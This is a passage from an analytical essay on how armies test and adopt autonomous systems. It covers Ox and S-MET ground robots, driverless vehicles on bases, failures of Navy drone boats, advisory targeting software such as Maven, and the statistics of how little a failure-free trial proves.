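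One of the six, American Rheinmetall, has already tried its Ox robot in snow. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army evaluates Ox robotic vehicle in winter conditions* reports the company's claim that the tests validated the robot's mobility and towing. The Army plans its own experiments at Camp Ripley in Minnesota with robots that haul supplies in Arctic conditions (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*). Heat caused trouble in California, and cold reduces the energy a battery can deliver, so these experiments will be a useful test of whether one electric robot can work in every climate.

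The Army is also trying driverless cars and vans on its own bases. The Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered companies up to $30 million in prizes for alternatives to the Pentagon's more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks. Five companies have reached the testing stage at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas, according to *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026). People drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map approved routes, and the Army will then demonstrate self-driving in phases. The Army has chosen a job with good roads, known routes and no enemy. But the bases are full of soldiers, so the pilot could also show how the Army reacts if an autonomous vehicle hurts one of them.

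### Cheap robots and urgent needs

Hardly any of these trials came with a published price, so they provide little evidence about cost. The 20-ton driverless trucks that Rheinmetall brought to Fort Irwin in July 2026 could complicate a prediction based on the price of the whole machine. A truck costs far more than a small carrier, but an army might still buy driverless trucks first because it already owns trucks and would pay mainly for the conversion. If that happens, the prediction should be based on the extra cost of making a vehicle autonomous.

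The Marine Corps' $20 million contract of June 2026 is stronger evidence of demand than any demonstration. Seck describes it as a first-of-its-kind production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles. It is still far smaller than the Army's contract for the S-MET, a vehicle that mostly follows a soldier or operates on a soldier's commands.

The third prediction has much better support. If the American supply robots stay on schedule, their assessment will come nearly a year after the request, and only then will the Army decide on production. Ukraine's ground robots completed about 178,000 missions from April to November 2026. Harper found in August that the ground robot page of the Pentagon's new Drone Marketplace still showed only a notice that it was under development. By then, Ukrainian units were ordering robots from an online market.

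Harper attributes some of the delay to terrain, since rough ground and obstacles make ground robots harder to field than air or sea drones. Ukraine's robots face the same difficulty, plus mines and attack drones, so terrain can't explain the gap between the two countries.

However, the war has also affected armies that are not fighting in it. West quotes the commander of 4 Brigade, Brigadier Tom Robinson, who valued equipment "proven on the battlefield in Ukraine". His brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027. The British and American armies can learn from Ukraine which robots are useful, so they may adopt them faster than armies at peace did in the 2010s. That would narrow the gap, but it would not show that urgency doesn't matter.

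### Failures in front of friendly forces

The US Navy's tests of drone boats offer the best recent evidence on what happens after an accident. In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in one exercise using Lattice, software made by the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their instructions and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Crews took until nine the next morning to tow them in. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post hostile to Anduril, quotes this account from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025).

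Four sailors added warnings to a routine follow-up report and complained that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and nobody reported that it had stopped using the software.

Shortly afterwards, in a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. In July, a software fault stalled a drone boat off California, and another ran into it and jumped over its deck, according to Reuters. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) suggests this was the first prominent accidental collision between two uncrewed boats. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris for autonomy software (Reuters).

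This sequence fits the fourth prediction quite well. There was no reported effect on the contract when thirty boats would not move, but the Pentagon paused a contract after a moving boat put a person in the water. The pause also followed a run of failures, though, so officials may have been reacting to poor reliability in general. And they paused a software contract without giving up on drone boats, a much milder response than the Army's to SWORDS.

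The idle boats also show a danger that doesn't arise with a single robot. Every boat ran the same software, so one fault was enough to stop them all. If each boat had instead had a one per cent chance of stopping, independently of the others, the Navy could expect to lose about one boat for every three groups of 30, and would practically never lose a whole group at once.

Aircraft have failed too. Reuters documented incidents in US tests of Anduril's Altius drone. Anduril called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. According to DroneXL (2025), the company then publicly acknowledged failures in its Altius and Ghost drones and in Lattice, and described them as an unavoidable part of development. It also said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no success rate. For a drone that an army may launch only once, the number of successful launches matters more than the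 hours flown.

Interest in the Altius continued after the reports. Eight months later, a version of it searched for targets at Fort Irwin in front of British officers, whose army did not own any. As far as the reports show, none of the failures had endangered friendly troops, so the continued interest also fits the prediction. But it would fit equally well if armies simply tolerate failures in development, a view that Anduril has an obvious interest in promoting.

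### AI without a vehicle

Much military AI is software with no vehicle. It sorts through images, suggests targets or drafts plans, and a person decides what to do with the result. Most complaints in the earlier cases don't apply to it. It has no engine for a sentry to hear and no turret that can swing towards friendly troops, and a squad doesn't need to guard the person who uses it. It also runs on computers that headquarters already have.

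These tools have spread quickly. Palantir's Maven Smart System, one of the best known, gathers intelligence on a shared map and uses AI to pick out possible targets. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project, said the system had more than 20,000 active users. By comparison, the Army's production contract for the S-MET led to 675 vehicles over about four years. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff, and two months later it counted 1.1 million users.

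Maven spread even though it wasn't cheap. In the same month as the user count, the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion, or about $64,000 per user, though the limit covers several years and the number of users was growing. Many people can use Maven at once, whereas each S-MET can serve only one squad at a time.

Still, user counts are a poor measure of acceptance. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user, and so does an analyst who opens Maven because a commander requires it. Neither figure shows how often people act on the software's output. Soldiers have resisted software too. For years they complained about DCGS-A, the US Army's intelligence system, and some units asked for Palantir's product instead. The figures support the prediction that advisory AI spreads faster than robots, but they don't show that soldiers trust it more.

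The British exercise in Kenya supports the same conclusion. The new robots had to connect to an AI targeting network that the Army was already using. Army commanders had accepted software that helps choose targets when they had at most a few ground robots to find them.

The robot cases are a poor guide to errors, because a targeting tool's mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's. Everyone nearby can see that a robot is stuck in mud. If a targeting tool overlooks an enemy vehicle, the vehicle doesn't appear on the target list, and nobody may ever find out. If the tool wrongly marks a house as a command post and someone bombs it, the mistake may not be visible in the rubble. A person who approves each strike can catch some false alarms, but can't review a target that the software never showed.

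Speed makes checking harder. If it took 20 minutes to go from detecting a target to striking it, including five for a person to check the evidence, making the process ten times faster would leave two minutes for everything. Even if every other step were instantaneous, the check would have to shrink from five minutes to two. Overreliance is a bigger danger with tools this fast than it was with robots that kept getting stuck.

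Software can also change after an army has approved it. An update can alter a targeting tool for all its users overnight, whereas the gun mounts on the SWORDS robots in Iraq stayed the same. Quick updates are useful for fixing faults, and would have helped the engineers of the Uran-9. But an update can also introduce a new fault, and the trials that justified approval tested an older version. Directive 3000.09's retesting requirement applies to weapons, so it generally doesn't cover tools that only recommend targets.

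The fourth prediction may therefore fail for advisory AI. Officers confined SWORDS because they had seen or heard of it moving by itself. A targeting tool could be wrong far more often without malfunctioning so visibly, and after a bad strike officers could blame the person who approved it. If so, armies will tend to keep faulty tools for too long, and journalists or official inquiries will expose the errors more often than military tests will. If a military's own tests revealed a serious hidden error in a widely used tool and the military withdrew it, that would be good evidence against this.

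### What a successful trial leaves open

After a trial of autonomous systems, an army may reject a useful one because of a single mishap, or accept an unsafe one because the trial was too short to reveal a rare error. A calculation shows that both mistakes can easily happen.

If a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

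(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect trial, at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05. The solution is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is very close to 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, *p* could still be as high as 0.00994, or about 1 in 100. This is the version for separate uses of the earlier calculation about hours of SWORDS tests.

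| True failure rate | Chance of a perfect record in 300 trials | Expected failures in 10,000 later uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 300 | 37% | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1 |

An army that cancelled any system after a single failure in 300 trials would reject a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about a quarter of the time, and would accept one that fails more than three times as often, 1 in 300, 37 per cent of the time. One failure should change the army's opinion of a system less than this rule implies, because the highest plausible failure rate is about 1.0 per cent after 300 trials with no failures and only 1.6 per cent after 300 trials with one.

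Hidden errors weaken the evidence further. If testers notice only half of a targeting tool's mistakes, 300 trials with no recorded mistakes are compatible with a failure rate of 2 per cent. If they notice one mistake in ten, the rate could be almost 10 per cent. The trials also have to be different enough to count separately. Even if four vehicles climbed the same hill 300 times, the army would learn little about how they would perform in a forest in Latvia. After a major update, the army can't simply add the new version's trials to the old ones.

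The severity of a failure matters as much as its frequency, so an army could reduce both kinds of mistake by deciding before a trial how many failures of each type it will accept. It might accept supply robots getting stuck on 30 of 300 trips, but stop the trial the first time an armed robot turned towards its own side. Engineers would then need to find out whether the cause was a fixable fault, such as a loose wire, or something that could happen again.

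All of this requires people to run trials and record what goes wrong, and the Pentagon has fewer independent people to check that work than it did in early 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from about 94 staff to 46. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services' own test organisations still carry out most of the tests, but the office exists to catch problems that a service misses or would prefer to overlook.

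Large exercises can't easily fill the gap. The sixth Project Convergence lasted ten days and had more than 90 things to evaluate, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). A robot that completed three missions a day without a failure would have finished with 30 successes, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 1 in 10 missions.

That may be enough for a supply robot. The unit that tries the Army's new infantry carriers in early 2027 could make 300 deliveries in 15 days if ten robots each made two trips a day, and a carrier that failed once in 100 trips would be far more dependable than the ones Ukraine already uses. The same unit would have to complete about 30,000 missions without an incident to show that an armed robot endangers friendly troops less than once in 10,000 missions. At 20 missions a day, that would take more than four years.
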